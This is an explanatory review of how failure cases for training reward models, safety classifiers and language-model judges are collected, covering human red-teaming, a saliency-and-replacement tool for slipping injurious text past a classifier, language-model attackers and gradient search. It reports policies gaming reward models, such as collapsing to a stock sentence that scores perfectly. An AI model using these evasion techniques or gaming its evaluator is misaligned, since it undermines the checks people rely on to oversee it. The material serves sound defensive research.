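# Where failure cases for training AI evaluators come from: people, assisted people, language models and gradient search

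## What is adversarial training data for an evaluator, and what makes a source of it good?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more robust by searching for inputs it gets wrong, labeling them with the right answers, and retraining the model with them added to its data. When the model is an evaluator, the inputs are another AI system's outputs, and the mistakes are wrong scores.

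An evaluator is a learned model that scores or classifies the outputs of another system, called the policy. Evaluators include reward models, which learn from human preferences between responses, safety classifiers, and language-model judges, which are general-purpose models instructed to give a verdict. Sometimes developers use an evaluator only to filter the policy's outputs. They also use evaluators, especially reward models, to train the policy to score higher, which makes small errors in the evaluator dangerous.

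### Why errors matter once a policy trains on the score

A developer who trains a policy against a reward model r usually maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Nothing in the expression refers to whether y is any good. It refers only to the score.

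A reward model that badly overrates one response in a thousand lets through only a few bad responses when used as a filter. But when it is used to train a policy, those responses earn more reward than anything else the policy can produce, so training makes them common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this statistically. The reward model learned from one distribution of responses and the optimised policy produces another, so accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one.

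In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show how far a model can raise an evaluator's score without solving problems correctly. They trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and its only reward was the score from a process reward model, an evaluator that grades the steps of a solution. With one such evaluator, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while the share of correct answers peaked at 3 or 4 percent. With another, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within a hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had collapsed to a single stock sentence announcing a step-by-step solution, which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error. A model this small would have failed most of these problems under any reward, so the low accuracy alone proves little. The important result is that the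 scores rose so much with so few correct answers. When the researchers reworded the solutions from the first experiment without changing their content, the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain.

Some errors do less harm than this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. If a bad response outscores the truly best one, maximising the score can lead the policy to the bad response. If the bad response scores above the policy's current average but below the best response, the policy may stall near it and improve slowly.

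### What counts as a failure

Most reward models learn from pairs. For a prompt x, a person has preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, σ gives 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on differences within pairs that somebody has collected. A kind of response that appears in no pair gets whatever score the model happens to extrapolate.

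Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, define a failure in the same terms. Take a preferred response and alter it in a way that leaves it good, or take a rejected one and alter it in a way that leaves it bad. Calling the altered versions z⁺ and z⁻, the reward model fails if

r(x, z⁺) < r(x, y⁻)  or  r(x, y⁺) < r(x, z⁻).

A classifier scores single outputs instead of comparing pairs, and accepts or rejects each one according to a threshold. Its dangerous error is the false negative, in which it accepts an output it was built to catch. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but rejects more acceptable outputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to catch story sentences that injure a character, and set the threshold so strictly that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

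Papers differ in how they use "false positive" and "false negative". Pathmanathan and Huang use "false positive" for a bad response with too high a score and "false negative" for a good response with too low a score, which is nearly the reverse of how the terms are used for safety classifiers. Whichever term is used, the error that a policy can exploit is a bad output with a good score.

### The loop

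Adversarial training of an evaluator runs as a cycle.

1. Train the evaluator on ordinary labelled data.
2. Attack it. An attacker, which may be a person, a model or an algorithm, searches for bad outputs that the target (the evaluator under attack) scores as good.
3. Have a reference judge rule on each candidate. The judge may be a human labeller, a second model or an automatic check, and its verdict stands as the correct one.
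4. Add the confirmed failure cases to the training data. A classifier gets the example with its true label; a reward model gets a new pair with the bad response on the losing side.
5. Retrain the evaluator.
6. Attack the retrained evaluator, and continue until the attacks dry up or the money does.

The last step matters because an attacker who keeps working against an old target keeps finding failures that the new one has already learned to avoid. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues switched to a partly retrained classifier midway through collecting their examples, to make the later ones more varied. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to attack reward models. They added about a thousand pairs, retrained from scratch each round, and found that their attack no longer worked after two rounds, though another attacker might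 still have found many failures.

There is also little reason to expect the cycle to end in a flawless evaluator. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), earlier work on scaling found that the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining on fresh human feedback slowed that growth, but each round helped less than the one before.

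### Four sources of attacks

Unaided people write candidates by hand and watch the target's score change as they edit. They need the score and nothing else.

People with tools do the same work with two kinds of help. A saliency display shows how strongly each word influences the score, and a menu lists replacement words, ranked by how far each would move the score in the attacker's favour. Making the menu requires only scores, but Ziegler and colleagues computed saliency from the target's gradients (the rates at which the score changes as the input changes), which requires access to the target's weights.

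Language-model attackers write the candidate failure cases themselves. A developer either prompts a model to produce them or trains it by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's score as part of the reward. Such an attacker needs only the evaluator's scores, so it is in much the same position as a policy being trained against that evaluator.

In gradient-based search, an algorithm replaces the writer. It uses the gradients to pick tokens (the word fragments that language models read) that push the score in the desired direction. This method requires access to the weights and tends to produce strings that no person would write, whereas the policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained on scores alone produced natural text.

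### The judging problem

Step 3 of the loop is hard because of the judging problem, which is that the target may give exactly the same score to a bad output it has missed and a good output it has rightly passed. So a favourable score counts as a failure only if something other than the target can tell that the output is bad.

In much of the work on image classifiers, the attacker changes a picture by an amount too small to matter and assumes that the correct label stays the same. An attacker who rewrites text freely can't assume this, because changing one verb in a story may remove the injury, and the classifier would then be right to pass the story.

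A second language model can serve as the reference judge if it is more accurate than the evaluator, even if it is too slow to replace it. Ziegler and colleagues object that if a language model knew better than their best classifier, there would be some way to extract what it knew, and "that would then be our new best classifier". This is a good argument when the better model could replace the classifier. But an evaluator has to be fast enough to run on everything the policy produces, while a reference judge has to rule on only a few thousand candidates and can use far more time and compute on each. Ziegler and colleagues rely on the same difference when they assume that people can examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in deployment. Adversarial training transfers the slower judge's knowledge to the evaluator, so it only works if that judge is better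 than the evaluator.

A better judge can still be unreliable, and the choice of judge changes the results a great deal. Bukharin and colleagues had people and two language models judge whether attacks against one large reward model had succeeded. People confirmed 83% of the attacks, one language model 71%, and the other 24%. Some of the gap comes from procedure, since the language models had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation and the people did not. Even so, the developer's training set would be very different if the judge confirmed 24% of the attacks rather than 83%.

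A search that keeps whatever the judge confirms also selects for the judge's mistakes, and it collects more of them the longer it runs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four language models and checked 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful against human labels. People agreed in 1,437 cases, or about one in five. Four published safety judges averaged only slightly better than chance in the same audit. Reported success rates were especially inflated for attacks that try thousands of variants, because eventually one variant produces a harmless response that the judge flags by mistake. The paper's suggested correction is to multiply an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm, so a reported 80% with a precision of one half becomes 40%. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones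 may do better.

An attacker that trains on a judge's verdicts can learn to score well without conveying the harmful request. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), an attacker rewarded only for success kept increasing its reward while its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests they were supposed to carry. One request was for a social security number, but the resulting prompt contained only formatting rules, and the safety evaluator still scored it as a success.

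Human judges also have trouble with adversarial examples. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each test example, and the labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary examples and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Attackers drift toward borderline cases because those are the easiest to get past the target, and those are also the cases where people disagree about the right answer.

### Five measures of a source

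Validity is the share of submitted candidates that the reference judge confirms. Pathmanathan and Huang require that a candidate clearly belong to one class, good or bad, and that the reward model's score contradict that class. They check the two conditions separately because an attacker can easily satisfy one while failing the other.

Yield is the number of valid failure cases per hour, per query or per dollar, and the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of sources. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares automated attackers on prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Each attempt took about 0.6 seconds of GPU time with the paper's own system and about 14 seconds with one rival, so a hundred attempts with the first could cost less than ten with the second.

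Yield is easy to confuse with attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker makes the target fail. The share of scenarios depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets at each one. One attacker in the same comparison broke 42.6% of scenarios on the first try and 87.4% within a hundred tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements. Comparing two rates requires knowing, for each, how many tries were allowed and which judge decided what counted as a failure.

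The resources a source uses include the labels and whatever it takes to build the attacker. In Bukharin and colleagues' work, ordinary training of a reward model and a policy took 224 processor-hours, and two rounds of adversarial training brought the total to 672. Most of the added time went into training the attacker twice.

Diversity is how different a source's failure cases are from each other. A common way to measure it is to convert each text into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and average the distances between the vectors. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, applied this method to a language-model attacker before and after reinforcement learning. Across three training runs, the average distance fell to between 61% and 63% of its original value, while the attacker's first-try success rate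 rose by at least 58 percentage points. So a source's yield can rise while its diversity falls. However, Damianakis and Psounis point out that attackers can inflate these distances by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant prefixes.

Coverage is the share of the target's actual kinds of failure that a source reaches. It is the most important measure for protection, but nobody can compute it directly because nobody has the full list of an evaluator's failures, so researchers substitute a list of their own. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an attacker activates, and reports that separately from the attacker's rate of discovery. *ASPIRE* (2026) counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Damianakis and Psounis report that a search that only exploited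 known successes had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% to 40.0%), but found fewer unique vulnerabilities by that count (24 to 81).

### When more data protects less

Yield and coverage can conflict, as this invented example shows. Suppose a reward model has ten kinds of failure, such as overrating long answers, flattering answers, or answers that repeat the question, and 25 valid examples of one kind are enough to fix it. Source A finds 60 valid cases an hour, all involving long or flattering answers. Source B finds 10 an hour, spread evenly over eight kinds. Each works for 20 hours.

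| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cases per hour | 60 | 10 |
| Valid cases after 20 hours | 1,200 | 200 |
| Kinds of failure reached | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Valid cases per kind reached | 600 | 25 |
| Kinds still open after retraining | 8 | 2 |

Source A has produced six times as much data as source B, but it leaves eight of the ten kinds of failure open, while B leaves two. Another 20 hours would double A's data without closing any of the eight. If the policy is equally likely to run into any of the ten kinds first during training, the chance that this kind is still open is 80% after A's data and 20% after B's.

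The example's conclusion depends on assuming that all ten kinds matter equally. If the policy's training nearly always led toward long answers, Source A would be the better choice. A policy that trains for long enough may also find the two kinds that Source B missed.

More data of the same kind may even do harm. Bukharin and colleagues got their best policies with about a thousand adversarial examples and worse ones with more. They hypothesize that this happened because the examples were so similar. Damianakis and Psounis cite a prompt-injection experiment in which the added attacks clustered on two templates. After the model was trained on them, the success rate of a family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

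Damianakis and Psounis also ran a comparison similar to the invented one. They gave two search strategies the same 529 attempts per scenario against the same agent. Refining an attack already known to be strong broke 67.0% of scenarios and succeeded with 20 of the 34 techniques on their list. Sweeping through the whole list broke 42.9% of scenarios and succeeded with 31 techniques. They didn't train a defender on either set of attacks, so we don't know which set would have protected the agent better.

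## What do unaided people find?

The simplest way to collect failure cases is to ask people to write them. A worker, usually from a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, writes an input and sees the target's verdict. If the verdict is right, she tries another input that she hopes is harder. Once the target gets one wrong, a second person labels the example, and the researchers keep it if the two agree.

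The main studies of this method date from 2019 to 2022, and the models they targeted were far weaker than today's evaluators, so their success rates no longer apply. Their findings on how workers responded to instructions, pay and an improving target are more likely to hold, because people have changed less than models have.

### Breaking a classifier of offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to fool a safety classifier. They had trained BERT, an early language model, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to separate offensive messages from safe ones. The workers tried to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Each worker could score up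 to five points, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the classifier, and in the next round workers had to fool both the original and the newest version.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. By then, 65% of the messages workers submitted would have fooled the original classifier but not the retrained one.

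The researchers then had workers continue a conversation between two people instead of writing single messages, and the workers' average score rose to 2.89. In one conversation, someone said they loved reading, and the worker replied that reading the menu didn't count. The reply contains no offensive word and is an insult only in light of the line before it. The classifier had trained only on single messages, and how well it held up against people writing those was a poor guide to how it would do in conversations.

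People who try to beat a classifier also write different offensive messages from people who don't. Dinan and colleagues asked a second group only to write offensive messages, and compared 100 of these with 100 from the first adversarial round. Profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and none of the adversarial ones. The adversarial messages more often used negation (23% versus 12%) and figurative language (19% versus 11%), and more often required knowledge of the world (14% versus 8%). The workers figured out these techniques from a few rejections, without being given a list.

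The two groups supplied training sets of the same size, so their results are directly comparable. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class. F1 combines the share of offensive messages the classifier catches with the share of flagged messages that are actually offensive, and is scored here out of 100.

| Test messages | Original classifier | After three rounds of ordinary data | After three rounds of adversarial data |
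|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because every adversarial message had to fool it. The final classifier's 67.6 slightly overstates its robustness, because workers wrote those messages to beat earlier versions of it. On Wikipedia comments, the final classifier caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, but 29% of the comments it flagged were inoffensive, up from 15%. So some of its robustness came from flagging more messages of every kind, and a stricter threshold might have achieved part of that gain without new data.

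### Adding a second reader

In that project, the attacker alone decided whether an adversarial message was offensive. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had other people check the attackers' judgements. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage makes the sentence definitely true, definitely false, or neither. This resembles an evaluator's task because the model must judge one text against another.

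Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. Writers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Those who succeeded also explained why the model had probably failed. Two other people then labelled the example, and a third broke any tie.

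One passage reported that a motorcyclist had collided with a lamppost. The writer claimed that the lamppost was stationary. The model judged that the passage didn't establish whether this was true, but the writer explained that lampposts don't typically move, and both checkers agreed with the writer. An attacker that swaps words for synonyms would be unlikely to produce this example, and a person can check it in seconds.

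| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Model wrong, according to the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model wrong, and other people agreed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed failure | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

Other people confirmed about 62% of the failures that writers claimed in the first round and 49% in each of the other two (the third row divided by the second). Without that check, the unconfirmed cases would have gone into the training data as corrections.

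The fall in confirmed failures from 18.3% to 8.1% may not be due to adversarial training alone, because several things changed between the first two rounds. Writers in the first round targeted a BERT model, while those in the second targeted a group of stronger RoBERTa models that had trained on the first round's data and another dataset. The higher limit on tries also kept writers working on passages they would earlier have abandoned, which could lower the rate. In the third round, Nie and colleagues added news, fiction and transcripts of speech to the Wikipedia passages. The rate on Wikipedia passages alone kept falling, to 6.9%, so the slight rise in the table reflects the new material.

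A cleaner test held the amount of training data fixed. When the researchers replaced half of an ordinary training set with adversarial examples, accuracy on held-out examples from the first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on a standard test barely changed (92.5% before, 92.3% after). The model therefore learned something from the adversarial examples that it did not learn from the same number of ordinary ones.

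However, some of the failures people find are specific to the model they attack. XLNet, which no writer had attacked, was trained on the same data as RoBERTa and scored 48.3% on the third round's test, compared with RoBERTa's 44.4%. The writers had found examples that were especially hard for RoBERTa, even after it was trained on thousands of similar ones. A developer who collects failures of one reward model and later switches to another should expect the collection to be less useful.

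### Does the data make a better model?

Two studies from 2021 seem to answer this question in opposite ways.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write five questions about each short Wikipedia passage and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to fool BERT, fool another model called ELECTRA, or write questions with no model to fool. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, and 741 people wrote questions.

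Training on adversarial questions helped models on adversarial tests. On a test that earlier researchers had built to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat one trained on ordinary questions by 9.1 percentage points. But on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, models trained on ordinary questions usually did better. For BERT, the advantage was significant on 9 of the 12 and exceeded 10 points on 6 of those. On a set of biomedical questions, the model trained on ordinary questions answered 35.1% exactly right, compared with 23.5% for the one trained on adversarial questions.

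Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked what would happen if collection went on for much longer. To make this feasible, they limited the task to writing NLI sentences about ten paragraphs. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. One group had no model to fool, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The final test set was about 1,000 sentences that researchers wrote about the same ten paragraphs, also with no model to fool.

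After four rounds, training on the ordinary data gave the best results. After 20, data from the group with the changing target was clearly the best, leading to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, and data from the group with the fixed target ranked between the two. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but by then ordinary data had stopped helping much, so spending the same money on more of it would not have matched the best result.

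Attacks on the fixed target were also less diverse than attacks on the changing one. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each sentence resembled its nearest neighbour in the same set. The similarity score was 41.2 for ordinary data, 41.9 for attacks on the fixed target, and 39.5 for attacks on the changing one. The differences are small, but they support retraining the target between rounds.

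These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of data against fixed targets. If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, they too would have reported that ordinary data was better.

The studies also differed greatly in how many examples they collected per passage. Wallace and colleagues ended with almost 700 usable examples per paragraph, enough to cover many of the ways a model can misread that paragraph. The training set of questions that fooled BERT had 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages, or about three each. A few hard questions on each of thousands of passages may not teach a model how to answer any particular kind of hard question.

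Most importantly, the two studies measured success on different material. The 26% improvement was on new sentences about familiar paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on two standard tests with other passages, all three did about equally well, and no better than the starting model. So neither study found a general benefit on unfamiliar material, and one found a loss.

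The loss may come partly from keeping only the successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of everything the adversarial workers wrote, whether or not it had fooled a model. These models usually did better than those trained on successful attacks alone, both on the outside datasets and even on earlier adversarial tests. Nie and colleagues also kept failed attacks as training data, although in their experiments examples confirmed to have fooled the model were much more useful for training than the same number of unchecked examples. The safest reading is that a training set should contain both successful and failed attacks, and that successful attacks alone misrepresent the task.

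The adversarial tests are arguably more relevant to an evaluator, since a policy in training moves toward whatever the evaluator overrates. But people wrote the attacks in these tests, so the results support only the claim that human-written failure cases protect a model against more human-written failure cases on similar material.

### What the pay rewards

Workers write what earns money for the least effort. Kaushik and colleagues paid everyone $0.75 for five questions, and paid adversarial workers another $0.15 for each question that the model got wrong, so a worker who fooled it five times doubled their pay. BERT was apparently good at finding dates and names, and workers noticed. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of those from ordinary workers began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Against explicit instructions, a few workers asked about the text of the passage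 rather than what it said, such as which number in it was one less than the largest, and questions like these fool the model without teaching it anything useful.

Like Wallace and colleagues, Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only when other people had confirmed the failure. They also raised the pay as the rounds got harder. Requiring confirmation removes the reward for a wrong label, but people can still earn bonuses by repeating a trick that works, since the tenth valid example of one kind earns as much as the first.

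*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired 324 people to red-team its chatbots, which means attacking them to find harmful behaviour. Each person tried to make the chatbot behave badly in conversations of a few turns, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets in an hour. A smaller group from the freelancing site Upwork earned $20 an hour.

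The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attacks each, and the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some of the prolific workers wrote a template that asked for an insult about some group beginning with some letter, then changed the group and the letter. They were paid by the conversation, so this was a sensible way to work, but it means the dataset contains far fewer ideas than attacks.

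Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was at drawing out harmful replies, and found that some were particularly good at it. The differences in volume and skill did not change their main comparisons between models. They matter more for coverage, because a dataset that depends on 50 people will mostly contain what those 50 think of.

Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating), and bullying. Of these five, attacks that sought non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are subtler. The tag "Other" was also common, so workers found harms that were missing from the researchers' list. Limiting workers to a fixed list would have missed those attacks, which is a good argument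 for leaving instructions open.

Open instructions also left gaps. In nearly 39,000 attempts by 324 people, the researchers observed no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though the chatbots had been trained partly on code. The released dataset also had no attacks that asked a chatbot to play a malevolent character, though a few researchers who knew the system well found in their own informal testing that this worked.

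### From attacks on a chatbot to training data for an evaluator

Workers in this project attacked the policy, but their attacks also provided training data for an evaluator. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected reply in a preference pair. Ganguli and colleagues used the pairs from 17,739 attacks on their largest prompted model to train a reward model for harmlessness.

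Unlike the failure cases in the other studies, these pairs weren't aimed at the evaluator's mistakes. The workers saw the chatbot's replies but never the reward model's scores, so they searched for bad replies regardless of how the reward model scored them. The reward model might already have ranked many of the pairs correctly. The pairs still give an evaluator examples of harmful replies produced under pressure, which ordinary conversations would rarely contain.

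One version of the chatbot came closer, because it drew 16 replies, ranked them with the reward model, and showed the worker the two that seemed least harmful. If a worker still got a harmful reply, either all 16 were harmful or the reward model had failed to screen one out. This version was the hardest to attack, although the researchers thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Rewarding evasion is also a failure in an evaluator, but workers asked only to provoke harm won't report it.

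### When people cannot tell

The method relies on people recognising bad outputs, but they often disagree even about ordinary conversations. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the same 1,000 attacks for success. Agreement between the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 among the reviewers alone. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion about what counts as harmful, and more careful instructions might reduce it.

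Technical answers are harder to judge. Some workers asked the chatbots how to make weapons or drugs, and the researchers were not sure those workers had the expertise to tell whether the answers would work. A confidently worded but useless answer may look like a success to someone who doesn't know chemistry. Ganguli and colleagues suggest hiring specialists, which would help, but there are fewer of them and they cost more than $20 an hour.

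People do worse on long or difficult tasks even when they have relevant skills. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared contractors with two language models at reviewing code with deliberately inserted bugs. Both models caught many more of the bugs than the contractors, who had experience with the programming language and spent a median of 50 minutes per task. The contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help, and some clearly lacked the specialised knowledge a task required. They were not the best programmers available, and the paper presents them only as representative of the people who supplied training data for ChatGPT. But an evaluator would learn from those people's judgements. If they miss most of the flaws in such code, they can't find the evaluator's failures on it or confirm the ones that somebody else finds.

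### Planting the flaw

To get around this difficulty, researchers on the same project had contractors insert flaws instead of finding them. The contractors added subtle bugs to code that a model had written and recorded what each bug was. The researchers then used the altered code to train CriticGPT, a critic, which is a language model that writes comments on what is wrong with a piece of code. Contractors substantially preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by humans and to those of a ChatGPT model that had only received instructions.

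A contractor who plants a bug knows where it is, so the code is already labeled before anyone has to judge it. An attacker who searches for failures must first find an output and then persuade someone else that it is bad. Planting a bug is also far easier than finding one in review. The original and altered code form a pair that suits reward model training, with the altered version labeled as the worse one. Because the two differ only in the bug, the evaluator cannot learn the difference from length or style.

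The guarantee covers only the planted bug. The original code may contain other bugs that nobody noticed, and a critic that points one out is right even though the record doesn't list it. The evaluator may also catch the planted bug easily, in which case it isn't a failure case. To produce a bug that the evaluator misses, the contractor has to see the evaluator's verdict and try again, which makes the work slow and repetitive again.

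A larger worry is that contractors plant the mistakes that occur to them, which may not be the mistakes a model makes. A person who breaks working code leaves one fault in an otherwise sound program. A policy trained against an evaluator may produce code that is wrong throughout but resembles code the evaluator rates highly. Similarly, in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, mathematical solutions scored higher because of their style. A critic trained to find a single planted fault has had little practice with outputs like these.

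## How much do saliency maps and rewriting suggestions help people?

Writing a failure case by hand is slow partly because the attacker has to guess which words affect the target's output. A saliency map or a list of suggested replacement words can reduce the guessing.

The most detailed test of such tools is the injury-classifier project at Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI alignment. Over several months, its researchers built a classifier, attacked it in three ways, and retrained it on the failures they found. They then measured how long people took to make it fail with and without a rewriting tool.

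### The injury classifier

The system's language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth to continue the story. The classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, meaning behaviour so harmful that a developer would never want an AI system to produce it.

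Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to count a sentence as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. The researchers chose this task because non-experts could judge it and small models could do it reasonably well.

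The classifier was a DeBERTa V3 model with 304 million parameters, and the researchers thought many of its failures came from its limited ability to understand text. They compensated with a very strict threshold, accepting a sentence only if the classifier estimated the chance of an injury at below about 0.2%. At that threshold, the filter rejected more than half of the sentences. Even so, raters who compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered ones slightly more than 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

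A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so a classifier can reject half of them and still leave many to choose from. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that he doubted a classifier could be so strict on tasks with fewer good answers. An evaluator of computer code, for example, might reject the only correct solution.

### Three rounds of attacks

| Round | Source of the text | Examples added |
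|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors writing from scratch | 1,492 |
| Paraphrased | GPT-3 rewriting the contractors' examples | 12,514 |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors rewriting existing snippets with the tool | 4,904 |

In the first round, contractors wrote both the opening and the final sentence while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if its score fell below 5% and they believed the final sentence still described an injury.

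For the second round, the researchers used GPT-3, then a leading language model, to paraphrase the manual examples. They showed it a few sample paraphrases and asked it to change names and details but keep the key events. They discarded every paraphrase the classifier caught and continued until each original had 5 to 10 that the classifier let through. People then checked whether those still contained an injury, which is much quicker than writing new examples. This round supplied about two thirds of the adversarial data, but all of it was paraphrased from the 1,492 manual examples.

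In the third round, contractors used the rewriting tool and again had to bring the score below 5%.

The researchers trained four classifiers, the original and one more after each round. They trained each one on 166,210 labelled snippets, removing one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so any difference between the classifiers came from the kind of data rather than the amount. Even the last classifier's training set was only about 11% adversarial.

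### How the rewriting tool works

A contractor using the tool started with a snippet that already contained an injury, so she didn't have to invent a scene. She edited the snippet until the classifier accepted it, and she could see the score change as she typed.

The tool also highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If f(x) is the classifier's output for snippet x, and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the saliency of that token is

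sᵢ = ‖ ∂f(x) / ∂eᵢ ‖

This is the size of the gradient. The tool highlighted the tokens with the largest values in yellow.

Saliency maps show the contractor which words the score is most sensitive to, but not what to replace them with. The maps use only the size of the gradient and discard its direction, so replacing a highlighted word could raise or lower the score. The gradient also describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a word is usually a large change.

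When the contractor clicked on a token, a second language model, trained to fill in blanks, suggested words that would fit there. The tool listed these replacements in a menu, ordered from the lowest to the highest score the classifier would give the edited snippet. The contractor could also click between two tokens to insert a new one.

The tool still needs a person to choose replacements that preserve the meaning. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier gives a score of 0.60 to a sentence in which a soldier stabbed a guard. The menu might list "greeted" (which would lower the score to 0.02), "surprised" (0.09) and "pierced" (0.35) as replacements for "stabbed". The first two lower the score most because they remove the injury, which "pierced" keeps. The contractor has to skip them and look further down the list, then repeat the process elsewhere in the snippet.

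The researchers published a record of one attack on the classifier trained after the manual round, in which suggested replacements produced most of the progress. The attack began at 3:27 p.m. with a snippet about searching a building full of bodies, which scored 0.67. Suggestions brought the score down to 0.27 by 3:35 and 0.066 by 3:42. The attacker then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 0.11. More suggestions lowered it to 0.0059, another edit by hand raised it to 0.072, and the next suggestions brought it to 0.0034. At 3:50, after 23 minutes, the snippet scored 0.002, just below the classifier's threshold of 0.0021.

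### How much time the tool saved

To measure the tool's effect, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors attack the original classifier and the final one. Attackers now had to get below the strict threshold of about 0.2%. In the main test, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which it was. Other people confirmed the injuries. A smaller experiment measured how long attacks took without the tool.

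The table gives the average minutes per failure case, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two rows convert these into hours of work for 1,000 cases.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case, original classifier | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Minutes per case, final classifier | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |
| Hours for 1,000 cases, original classifier | 333 (267–400) | 217 (200–233) |
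| Hours for 1,000 cases, final classifier | 733 (517–1,117) | 433 (400–483) |

For 1,000 cases, the tool saved about 117 hours on the original classifier, where contractors worked roughly 1.5 times as fast with it, and about 300 hours on the final one, where they worked roughly 1.7 times as fast. These savings are useful but smaller than the researchers had expected. Before the comparison, Ziegler had guessed that the word-replacement menu made attacks about ten times faster.

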